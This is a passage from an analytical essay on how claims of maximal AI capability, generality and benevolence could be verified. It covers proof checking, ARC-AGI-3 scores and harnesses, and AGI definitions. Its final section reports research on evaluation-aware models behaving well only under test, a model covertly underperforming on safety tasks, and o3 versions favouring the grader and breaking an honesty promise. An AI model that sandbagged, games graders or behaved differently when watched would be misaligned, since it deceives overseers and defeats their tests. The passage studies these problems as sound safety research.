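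A judge who will accept a tiny risk of error can use Rūsiņš Freivalds's much faster test, which takes only about *n*² steps. The judge picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones, multiplies it by *B* and then by *A*, and compares the result with *C* times *r*. The results always agree if *C* is right and agree at most half the time if it is wrong, so the probability that a wrong answer passes 20 independent trials is below one in a million.

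A judge can't test most proofs this way, because they aren't a single formula or product. But a proof can be written in a language such as Lean, explicitly enough for a small program to check every step. In August 2026, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI published ten results in 249 pages, each with a Lean proof. Few people could vouch for that much new mathematics by reading it. With Lean, the judge mainly has to trust the checker and confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim. Without such a check, mistakes can get through. Xataka reports that OpenAI had to withdraw three papers in October because of a sign error.

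A judge can also question the system, in what computer scientists call an interactive proof. Suppose a machine claims that two large networks of dots and lines are different, rather than one network drawn in two ways. The judge secretly picks one at random, shuffles the labels on its dots and asks the machine which one it was. If the networks differ, a powerful enough machine can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled copy contains no clue, so the machine can only guess, and its chance of giving 20 right answers in a row is again less than one in a million.

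In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that this approach extends, with cleverer questions, to any claim that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory. A judge with modest computing power can check such a claim even if settling it would take an astronomical time. Examples include claims about which side wins with perfect play in many board games of limited length. The theorem assumes that the machine can answer the judge's questions, which may require enormous computing power.

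Methods like these remove one reason for scepticism about very capable systems, namely that humans couldn't recognise their achievements. But a successful check only raises the minimum ability we should credit a system with, unless the claim under test is itself about the best possible result. The Jacobian formula doesn't show whether a system took a minute or a year to find it, or how much of the work the system did. Ramos and colleagues note that the announcement credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question.

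Judges can also underestimate work they have checked. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that the researchers Or Zamir and Ryan Williams found a second major result in the 9/4 paper, a minimum size for circuits that look for repeats in a list. Progress on that problem had been stalled since the early 1970s. OpenAI hadn't announced the result, and Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone there had noticed its significance.

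### The Einstein test

*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) proposes a more ambitious check, testing whether a machine with only the knowledge available before a great discovery can make the discovery itself. The main example is special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. The discovery must have required new concepts, so the test excludes lucky accidents, such as penicillin, and results of exhaustive search.

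Developers would first submit their training method to a committee, which would reveal the discovery it had chosen. The committee would assemble a dataset containing nothing from after a chosen cutoff date, and the developers would train the system on it. Historians of science would supply the questions that puzzled people at the time, worded so that they didn't hint at the answer or imply that there was one. The system could request experiments, and a separate team would report the results of any that people of the period could have carried out. The system would pass if its theory was formally equivalent to the historical one or included it.

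This would be much better evidence than an exam, because the system couldn't have read the answer. But hints would be hard to keep out. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had published much of the mathematics of special relativity by 1905, so the difficulty of the test would depend largely on the date the committee chose. The committee's choice of questions would also help the system, since knowing which puzzle is worth years of work is part of making a discovery.

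Benrimoh and colleagues argue that a system that passes the test must at least match the greatest human insights, and so may be able to surpass them. But the test can't distinguish a system that equals Einstein from one far beyond him, because everyone who rediscovers relativity gets the same theory. Benrimoh and colleagues also say that a machine that needs far more resources than its human predecessors did probably has room for improvement, so it could pass without being maximal. Failure would show little too, because they allow that a system might need today's larger body of data.

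They suggest a second phase, in which successful systems work on unsolved problems. This avoids the filtering problem. AI systems' solutions to open problems in 2026 resemble the work of this second phase more than that of the first. Still, we may have to wait decades to learn whether the ideas in a new solution change a field as relativity did.

### Whether capability in general has a limit

Proving that a system is maximally capable in general would require limits that cover everything a capable system might do. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit on a superintelligence: the physics of computation, the need to run experiments in real time, the difficulty of manipulating matter, incomplete knowledge, computational complexity, and logic.

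The physical limits on computation are precise but extremely high. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A data centre using a gigawatt could therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second. Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation is around 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram of computer. Neither is much use as a standard for capability, because no existing machine comes close and we can't use either to calculate how well a machine could design a drug or settle a lawsuit.

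Limits on experiments and materials are closer to what people care about, but harder to state exactly. If doctors need to follow patients for five years, intelligence can't make those years pass sooner. But a clever enough system might find an early sign in the blood that predicts the outcome, or simulate the disease accurately. To derive an upper bound on capability from the five years, someone would have to prove that no such shortcut exists. Genewein and colleagues similarly point out that not every logically possible arrangement of matter can be built with finite space and energy, and that building things takes time. This doesn't prove that a particular useful arrangement is out of reach.

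Missing information sometimes limits performance to a level that is easy to reach. Nobody can expect to guess more than half of a series of fair coin tosses correctly. A child who says "heads" every time reaches this limit and is therefore a maximal predictor of coin tosses, so being maximal at one task can mean very little. For weather or elections, we don't know how much of the uncertainty is unavoidable, so we can't tell whether the best forecaster has reached the limit.

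Results about computational complexity can give exact limits, as the matrix result does, but many depend on unproven assumptions. Genewein and colleagues add that these results often concern the worst cases. A delivery firm, for example, needs good routes for real towns, not the shortest possible route on every conceivable map, and approximate methods often find good routes with far less computation than the worst-case limit would suggest.

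The firmest limits come from logic, and they count against a maximal system. Since no procedure solves the halting problem, every system fails on at least one question about whether some program will ever stop. Someone could build a second system that behaves exactly like the first but has the right answer to that question written into it. The second system surpasses the first, and a third could surpass the second in the same way. No possible program is therefore maximal if the tasks include all questions of this kind and we ignore the slight extra storage each added answer needs.

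One could reasonably restrict the tasks to things people want done, on the grounds that nobody cares about most of these questions, but the theorems would then no longer supply a limit. Genewein and colleagues concede that nothing on their list easily settles whether a superintelligence could simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. AIXI doesn't help either, because only its average score is the highest possible.

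### What would convince a sceptic

Evidence that a system surpasses all humans should include a fair contest with leading experts who have had time to study the system and look for weaknesses. Before 2022, it would have seemed unreasonable to doubt that the Go program KataGo surpassed all humans, but an amateur with the right trick could beat it. If thousands of well-informed people searched for such tricks over several years and found none, it would be reasonable to accept that a system surpasses all humans, but only at the kinds of task they had tried.

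If the claim covers all existing systems, the rivals should include the strongest general models, as well as programs with similar budgets and tools trained specifically to beat the system. Developers would also have to enter their unreleased models, and even then the verdict would hold only for the date it was reached.

If a system is claimed to be the best possible at one task, a sceptic can ask for a proof of the limit and a demonstration that the system reaches it. The proof and the demonstration must concern the same quantity. A program that never loses at draughts has the best possible guaranteed result, but it may not win the most games. Similarly, a matrix multiplication algorithm with the optimal exponent may not be the fastest way to multiply two particular matrices.

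The most ambitious claim covers all possible systems and capability in general. To support it, somebody would have to draw up a list of tasks, prove the limit of performance on each, and show that one system reaches all of those limits. That system would be a maximum for the list, whatever weights people gave the tasks. At present the list could include draughts and guessing coin tosses, but not running a hospital or writing a novel, because nobody knows what the best possible hospital or novel would be.

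## Generality: what a perfect test score shows

Any list of tasks leaves most tasks out, so a claim of generality has to be about how a system handles tasks that nobody prepared it for. The best-known attempt to measure this is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The top score rose from 0.5 per cent to 100 per cent in eight months, but the foundation doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of AGI.

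### The games and the people who played them

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which a player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and gets no instructions. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine rules from the earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing video games.

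The foundation published 25 of the 135 games as a demonstration and keeps the rest hidden, 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for a competition. It made the hidden games harder than the public ones and different from them, so that practising on the public games would help less.

To test human performance, the foundation recruited 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games. Ten people attempted each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they saw it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that at least two testers solved each one, and a typical person could still fail many of them. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, writes that humans reliably score above 90 per cent, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the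 foundation's logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, the foundation takes roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, divides this by the number the system took, and squares the result. If people needed 10 actions and a system needs 20, it gets 25 per cent for the level. If it needs 100, it gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last five fifteenths.

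So a score is not the percentage of games solved. A system that matches people on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 per cent, while one that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25 per cent. The squaring is a choice, and without it the second system would score 50 per cent and rank above the first.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can think for any length of time between them. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but the score measures only how efficiently a system uses moves.

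### From half a per cent to 100 per cent

When the foundation released the test, the best commercial model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.5 per cent. Recordings of such attempts are more informative than the scores. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions using the false theory that clicking teleported its character. The second level required the real rule, which involved pushing things and matching shapes, and the model never recovered. Someone who saw only the first level would have concluded that Opus understood the game.

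These are the main scores since then:

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 without naming the harness. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that this score came from the provider adapter, and also gives the lower score from the standard harness.

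ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. Before the launch, the foundation had expected a machine that solved a game to need many more actions than a person. Astra also wrote notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. The notes are some evidence that it had worked out the rules and hadn't blundered through the levels as Opus once did.

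### Why Astra has two scores

The two scores come from different harnesses. At first the foundation gave models as little surrounding software as possible, on the grounds that a real AGI wouldn't need human help. It had seen that a specially designed harness could mislead. One from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game and left it at 0 on another.

In July OpenAI objected that the official set-up made its models look worse than they were. The software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the oldest messages instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it used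 one set-up for everyone, without any company's special settings, to keep the comparison fair.

By September, ARC Prize was testing models in both ways. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under identical, minimal conditions, and the adapter to find out how well a model does with the memory features its developer built.

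The difference in memory between the adapter and the standard harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", but only 62.7 per cent in the standard harness at the maximum setting.

IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* warns that a test-taker may look clever because it used a shortcut, or stupid because the procedure is unfamiliar. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to nonverbal cues. A tuned harness can make a system look more capable than it is, and one that discards the system's memory after each move can make it look less capable. The adapter seems to allow a fairer test of whether Astra can learn new games as well as people can, because nobody wiped the human testers' memories after each move. But the system that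 scored 99.9 per cent is Astra together with the adapter, so a claim based on that score has to be about both.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* says rival developers can't access the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter relies on documented features that any developer can use with OpenAI's models.

Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent are not directly comparable, though many reports compare them, because they come from different harnesses. The Next Web, which had also made that comparison, gives the like-for-like figures as 62.7 per cent for Astra and 7.8 per cent for Sol, which is still a large improvement.

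The choice of harness can change which system ranks first. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2 per cent on the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3. The foundation's list of results, which evidently gives adapter scores for such models, has GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent and Fable 5.2 at 97.7. If we count the two conditions as two tasks, neither system surpasses the other.

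### What a score at the ceiling hides

Benchmark saturation makes different systems look the same. At least ten models in ARC Prize's list have exactly 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the series, where the task is to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Two of these models came out on the same day in September:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
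| GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.00% |

They look equal if you compare only the first column. The harness may account for some of the gap in the last column, but even on the standard harness, Astra's 62.7 per cent is far above 35.

Systems of different ability can get the same perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. The scoring rules limit the credit for beating the human median and cap each game's score at 100 per cent. A system that needs exactly as many actions as the median successful tester on every level gets 100 per cent, and so does one that needs half as many. A perfect score also doesn't show that a system surpasses all humans, because the standard is the median successful tester, not the best one.

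The sample is also small. If we count each of the 55 hidden games as a pass or a fail, a system that fails 1 in 100 new games of this kind still has about a 58 per cent chance of passing them all.

A system can also score well without being general. The foundation released a program that gets 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human players' moves. Less trivially, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes several custom harnesses that had reached 99 or 100 per cent on the public games by the end of July, when the best commercial models were still far behind on the hidden ones. The 2025 preview competition was won, with 12.6 per cent, by a small neural network that learned which moves would change the picture but couldn't write a sentence or a computer program. The preview used different games, so that score isn't directly comparable with Sol's 7.8 per cent.

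Keeping the games secret prevents a model from memorising them, which is the usual form of contamination, but it doesn't stop a developer from generating millions of similar games and training on those. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with its first two tests. While solving a puzzle from one of them, Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' standard numbering of colours in its reasoning, though the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the name of the test. Such training would produce real skill at this type of puzzle, but it would make a high score much weaker evidence that the system can cope with something unfamiliar. Nobody can tell from the score alone how much of this training took place.

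The score also leaves out cost. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. Human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 if they solved it, so Astra was roughly twenty times as expensive as a successful person. If "as efficiently as a human" covers money as well as moves, Astra didn't meet that part of the foundation's definition. But prices fall quickly, and the expense is only a weak argument against calling Astra intelligent.

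### What the foundation concludes

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone and a step change in what AI can do, but gives two reasons for not calling Astra an AGI. The games are narrow in scope and format, and their rules and goals are fixed. The same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a definite end. Much of ordinary life lacks fixed rules and goals. A person who starts a business, for example, has no definite end point, and customers may react differently to the same offer on different days.

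AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the test measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, which are only part of human intelligence. He thinks there will probably never be a single test for something that is supposed to be general.

The foundation designs its tests to measure what it calls the residual gap between AI and human-level intelligence, so low scores are more informative than high ones. If a machine can't solve a puzzle that ordinary people can, it lacks something that people have. Catching up removes one objection to the machine's generality, but others may remain. Machines had already caught up on two of the foundation's tests, and Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4, which is about inventing new ideas, in early 2027.

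Alberto wonders whether we can speak of AGI while people can still design a test that is easy for humans and impossible for AI. This suggests that if capable designers tried for years to make such a test and kept failing, their failure would be a better sign of general intelligence than any score. It would be good evidence that the system's abilities had no large gaps by human standards.

### Astra and the older tests

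AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades, and found no generally accepted test. Some are quite different from puzzle games. To pass the Lovelace test, a machine must create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it. The robot student test requires a machine to enrol at a university and earn a degree, and the employment test requires it to do ordinary human jobs. In the coffee test, described in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

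The comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models, not Astra, for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test. The scores that AGI Society highlights for Astra come from mathematics, exam questions, office work, programming and the ARC games, all of which a system can do through a computer. None of these tests physical tasks, such as finding the kettle in an unfamiliar kitchen. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports the comparison's conclusion that the published evidence doesn't yet establish that Astra is an AGI, and points out that the lack of a test for an ability doesn't show that Astra lacks that ability.

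That is right, and it means a sceptic can't count the coffee test as a failure if nobody has run it. It also means a believer can't substitute another model's results. AGI Society objects in particular to crediting Astra with the Navier–Stokes work mentioned earlier, since a different model produced the proposed proof and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. Excellent proofs from one model and excellent game play from another don't show that either model can do both.

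### Definitions with levels and scores

Other researchers have tried to define AGI by measuring breadth directly. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework from Google DeepMind researchers, rates systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th. A "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. Each level can apply to a narrow task or to a wide range of mental tasks that includes learning new skills, so a chess program can be superhuman and narrow.

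Rating a system on this scale is clearer than asking whether it is an AGI, but the evaluator still has to choose the tasks and find skilled adults to compare the system with. The scale's highest level is outperforming all humans, so it can't identify a maximal system.

Diario TI also reports that analysts at the research firm Forrester classified Astra, by their own criteria, as an early form of competent AGI because it learns, collaborates and builds tools. They conceded that it retains what it learns only for a session and that its collaboration is still unreliable, so their classification depends on how much weight they give these weaknesses.

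Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results, and choose ten broad abilities:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
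- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them accurately
- vision
- hearing
- speed

Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 per cent, and a total of 100 per cent counts as AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. OpenAI has released several stronger models since, but GPT-5's results still show how uneven a model's abilities can be. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, which includes remembering a story or a user's correction later.

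An average can hide a gap like this. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for memory would score 90 per cent, but it would be like a colleague who forgets everything overnight. That hardly matters for some jobs but makes the colleague useless for others. Hendrycks and colleagues require 100 per cent for AGI, so on their definition excellent mathematics can't make up for the missing memory.

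A more basic problem with giving machines tests designed for people is that a machine's abilities may not go together in the way a person's do. In humans, different abilities tend to go together, so a short test of one can predict how somebody will cope with tasks it doesn't contain. A person who can explain a legal contract can nearly always remember doing so the next day, but an AI system that can explain one may well not. Testers therefore have to check many more abilities separately in a machine before they can infer that it has the rest.

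### Why nothing is best at every possible task

All these definitions concern tasks that people do or could do. If "general" instead means good at every possible task, a mathematical result called the no-free-lunch theorem makes the idea almost empty. Suppose a light is red or green each day. A system sees its colour on two days and has to predict the third. There are eight possible sequences:

| First two days | Third day red | Third day green |
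| --- | --- | --- |
| red, red | possible | possible |
| red, green | possible | possible |
| green, red | possible | possible |
| green, green | possible | possible |

After each pair of days, the system's prediction is right for one of the two sequences in that row and wrong for the other. So it is right for exactly four of the eight sequences, whether it always predicts the colour it saw last, always predicts the opposite, or always predicts red. If all eight sequences are equally likely, no method is better than any other, and experience does not improve the system's predictions.

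The theorem extends this to more complicated problems. Averaged equally over all possible patterns, every learning method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen, so all systems tie for the maximum. This goes further than the earlier result that every policy is maximal if nobody weights the environments, because here even the averages are the same.

Our world isn't like that average. If the light keeps its colour on nine days out of ten, predicting no change is right 90 per cent of the time, and predicting a change only 10 per cent. A learner does well by assuming the kinds of regularity that its surroundings contain, and the theorem implies only that the same assumption would do badly in some other surroundings.

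Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argued in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general to us only because we can't imagine most of the problems we can't solve. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that, under the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some extent. But he said brains and today's large AI models are general because, given enough time, memory and data, they could in principle learn anything a computer can compute.

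LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, and that what a system could do with unlimited resources isn't what matters in practice. He supported this with a calculation about vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, they can carry 2^1,000,000 different patterns. A simple visual task assigns yes or no to each pattern, so there are 2 to the power 2^1,000,000 such tasks. He estimated that the brain's connections hold at most about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, which allows at most 2 to the power 3.2 × 10¹⁵ different brains. Almost all of the tasks are therefore beyond any possible brain.

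The calculation is right, and it would hold for a much smaller eye. With 52 on-or-off signals, there are more possible tasks than possible brains on LeCun's figures, because 2^52 is about 4.5 × 10¹⁵. But the same is true of any machine with a limited memory, so if this means that humans aren't general, nothing ever could be. Nearly all of these tasks are also arbitrary lists of answers with no pattern, which nobody would want a system to learn. Hassabis's usage seems more helpful for deciding whether a system is an AGI.

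LeCun's point matters more for the claim that no other system is more general. Hassabis's condition can't support that claim, because many systems could learn anything computable given unlimited time and memory, and they would all be equally general in that sense. With limited resources, LeCun is right that a system that is good at some tasks will be worse at others. Anyone who makes the claim therefore has to choose a range of tasks. Choosing the tasks that people care about is reasonable, but people may care about different ones in 2050, and a system that is the most general today could lose that position without changing.

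### Evidence that should move a sceptic

The people who doubt a system have the strongest motive to find what it can't do, so they should write the tasks, and do so after its developers have finished it. ARC-AGI-3 goes some way towards this, but its designers made the games before Astra came out, and the foundation admits a small risk of leaks from the 55 games it runs on companies' servers. The tasks should also vary in kind, because we would learn more from asking a system to negotiate a lease, diagnose a sick houseplant and rehearse a choir than from giving it a thousand new puzzle games.

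The system, including its harness, has to stay the same throughout the test. A sceptic can fairly insist that the same system negotiates the lease and rehearses the choir, since a company may have several versions of a model at different settings and report the best result from each. The Next Web reports that Fortune found five changed figures in OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra. One of them, a cybersecurity score for GPT-5.6 Sol, had risen from 5.5 to 11.5 per cent because it now came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy.

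Testers should state how much time, money, memory and human help the system may use, and allow its rivals the same. Majumdar includes such limits in his definition of AGI, and the two Astra scores show why they are needed. People use their own memories, so it would be reasonable to let each developer use its own memory features, provided that nobody rewrites the software between tasks.

Testing whether a system learns during use takes more than one session. For example, testers could teach the system the rules of an unfamiliar filing system on Monday, correct two of its mistakes on Tuesday, and return it to the files after two weeks of other work. If it repeated the mistakes, it would lack an ability that most office workers have. Developers shouldn't retrain it in the meantime, unless retraining is part of the system they are making claims about and they include it in the system's cost.

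A test of maximal generality has to include physical tasks, because a rival that matched the system being tested at every written task and could also make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would surpass it. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical tasks because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its motors and sensors, which is sensible for deciding whether a system has human-level intelligence. Testers could partly separate the mind from the motors by giving every system the same robot body, so that a failure was less likely to be caused by a weak grip.

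The testers should also publish every failure. Suppose a hundred opponents each submit ten tasks and the system fails 12 of the thousand. A sceptic would learn more from a list of the 12 failures than from the score of 98.8 per cent, because the list would show whether the failures were unrelated or included, for example, every task that took longer than a week.

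## Benevolence: why good conduct is weaker evidence than good results

The tests described so far measure a system's abilities. Benevolence is a disposition, so it concerns how the system will use those abilities, including when nobody is checking. We need to know whether a most benevolent system could exist before asking how anyone could observe its benevolence.

### Whether benevolence has a maximum

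Suppose a dying patient asks two AI systems whether she will live to see her daughter's wedding. One gently tells her that she almost certainly won't. The other gives her more hope than the evidence supports, so that her last weeks are happier. The first is more honest and the second more comforting, so neither surpasses the other and neither is a maximum. Weighting honesty against comfort would rank them, but people who disagree about what the patient should hear will disagree about the weights too. They also disagree about whose good counts. A system that puts its user first will sometimes choose differently from one that cares equally about strangers, future people and animals.

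Even if everyone agreed on the weights, there might be no best system. If a system could give any sum to famine relief, then whatever it gave, it could have given a pound more. Real budgets are limited, and a finite set of options always includes at least one that no other option beats. But then the amount of good a system does depends largely on its budget, and a system with £100 to give may be as benevolent as one with £1 billion.

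It seems better to call a system maximally benevolent if it always chooses what it judges to be the best act available. No disposition can surpass that one, and several systems could share it. The definition fails when none of the available acts is best, and someone still has to say which acts are better than others.

Prohibitions, such as never deceiving users, are easier to define, but a computer that is switched off satisfies them perfectly. Testers must therefore also require the system to do some good, which means they again have to weigh the good against the harm. Even if somebody settled all this and wrote down what a benevolent system would do in every situation, a sceptic would still have to find out whether a particular system would do it.

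### Why motives matter

A correct proof shows that a system has solved a problem, whatever its motive, and even a much weaker judge can often check the proof. Good conduct is weaker evidence of benevolence, because a system may behave well only while it is being watched. For example, a cashier who never steals while the manager is watching may be honest or merely careful, and the manager can't tell which from that behavior.

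Suppose a tester gives equal probability to the hypotheses that a system is benevolent, that it is careless and misbehaves in 1 per cent of situations, and that it behaves well only when something indicates a test. After 1,000 clean tests, the tester can almost rule out carelessness, because a careless system would have only about a 0.004 per cent chance of passing them all. The record was equally likely under the other two hypotheses, so the probability of each has risen from a third to about a half. A million more tests of the same kind wouldn't raise the probability of benevolence any further.

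A system can look better than it is on a test of conduct, but on a test of ability it can only look worse, because it can hide an ability but can't fake one. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as research on capabilities. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the hidden scoring items on the safety tasks and about 16 per cent on the capabilities tasks, according to figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. The post also quotes Marcus Williams, who sees no evidence that the underperformance was strategic and suggests that Astra may have found the tasks dubious without wanting to refuse them openly.

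### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states the manager's problem mathematically. A system is aligned when its aims match what people intend for it. Alignment differs slightly from benevolence, since people may intend harm, but the same reasoning applies to both.

A test procedure can produce only a finite set of histories, which are sequences of inputs and responses. A hypothesis about a system specifies how the system would respond in every possible history, tested or not. The responses may depend on a signal, which is anything the system can detect that is correlated with testing, such as the wording of its instructions. Santos-Grueiro calls a system evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on such a signal. The system needn't realise, in any human sense, that it is taking a test. A test can verify a hypothesis only if no other hypothesis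 gives the same probability to every possible set of results. Statisticians call this condition identifiability.

The theorem assumes that testers see only finitely many of the possible histories, that the hypotheses under consideration include systems whose behaviour depends on the signal, and that two of these hypotheses agree in every tested history but differ in at least one untested history. The probability of any record is the probability of the testers' inputs multiplied by the probability of the system's responses. Both factors are the same under the two hypotheses, so each record has the same probability under both, and the test can't distinguish them. Passing the test shows that a system belongs to a class of systems that would all have passed, but not which disposition it has.

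The third assumption nearly states the conclusion, and it would be enough even if the system never detected any sign of testing. Evaluation awareness matters for a different reason. Testers who keep sampling will probably run into bad conduct that is scattered at random among the situations a system might face, but if it occurs only where signs of a test are missing, they will never find it unless they remove those signs.

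In a simulation, Santos-Grueiro had programs cross a grid containing deadly lava. During tests, visible guardrails always surrounded a bridge, but in later use they were present only half the time. One program always steered away from the lava, while another took a shortcut wherever guardrails were sparse. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. In use, their failure rates were 0.024 per cent and 48.4 per cent.

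Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behaviour can differ between testing and use. If *I* is the information that a system's surroundings give it about whether it is in a test, the probability of any act can differ by at most

$$\sqrt{2I}$$

where *I* is in nats, a unit of about 1.44 bits. If tests and real uses are equally common, a signal that is right 55 per cent of the time carries about 0.005 nats, and the limit is 10 percentage points. Testers can therefore gain a good deal by making tests resemble ordinary use. Small leaks still matter, however. With the same 0.005 nats, a system that never misbehaves in tests could misbehave in about 1.4 per cent of uses, by reacting to some detail that occurs in that share of uses and in no test.

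To show that such systems can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 1,500 examples to answer "refuse" when its instructions described an evaluation and "comply" when they described ordinary use, whatever the user had asked. With exactly those instructions, the model gave the intended answer to every new request. With reworded instructions, it did so in only 459 of 2,880 cases. It gave neither answer about two thirds of the time. In nearly all the remaining cases it answered "refuse", 458 times when the new wording described an evaluation and 501 times when it described ordinary use.

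Santos-Grueiro offers this as a reply to people who expect training to favour simple, unconditional behaviour. But the training examples rewarded the switch directly, so the experiment shows that a developer can easily create one, but not how often one arises by accident. Rewording the instructions also exposed the switch at once, because the model stopped behaving as it had in the standard test. A more capable model would presumably recognise an evaluation however the tester described it.

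Behavioural tests are still useful despite the theorem, as Santos-Grueiro says. They find violations, measure how robust good conduct is within the range they cover, and screen out incompetent systems. Good conduct in these tests is compatible with bad conduct in situations they leave out, but it doesn't imply deception.

### Siding with the grader

A system could behave well only in tests without being malicious. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's outputs and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model may learn to do what its users and developers want, or just what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the right things, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned.

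Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whose preferences models follow by changing what the models believed about those preferences. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, about a world in which the grader prefers one thing and users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the copies then behave differently, the difference shows whose preference the model follows.

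The documents had to describe a conflict, because when early versions described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that a fictional EU law favoured a certain style of code, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may treat the contrast as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and submitted the code that users preferred. To check their method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had been trained to please.

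They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Most of the tests concerned harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, though the trend was stronger in some than in others.

Another test forced the model to choose between keeping its promise to be honest with a supervisor and completing its task. The table gives the percentage of runs in which it broke the promise. In the documents, the leadership always wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

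| Version of o3 | Believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Believing the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

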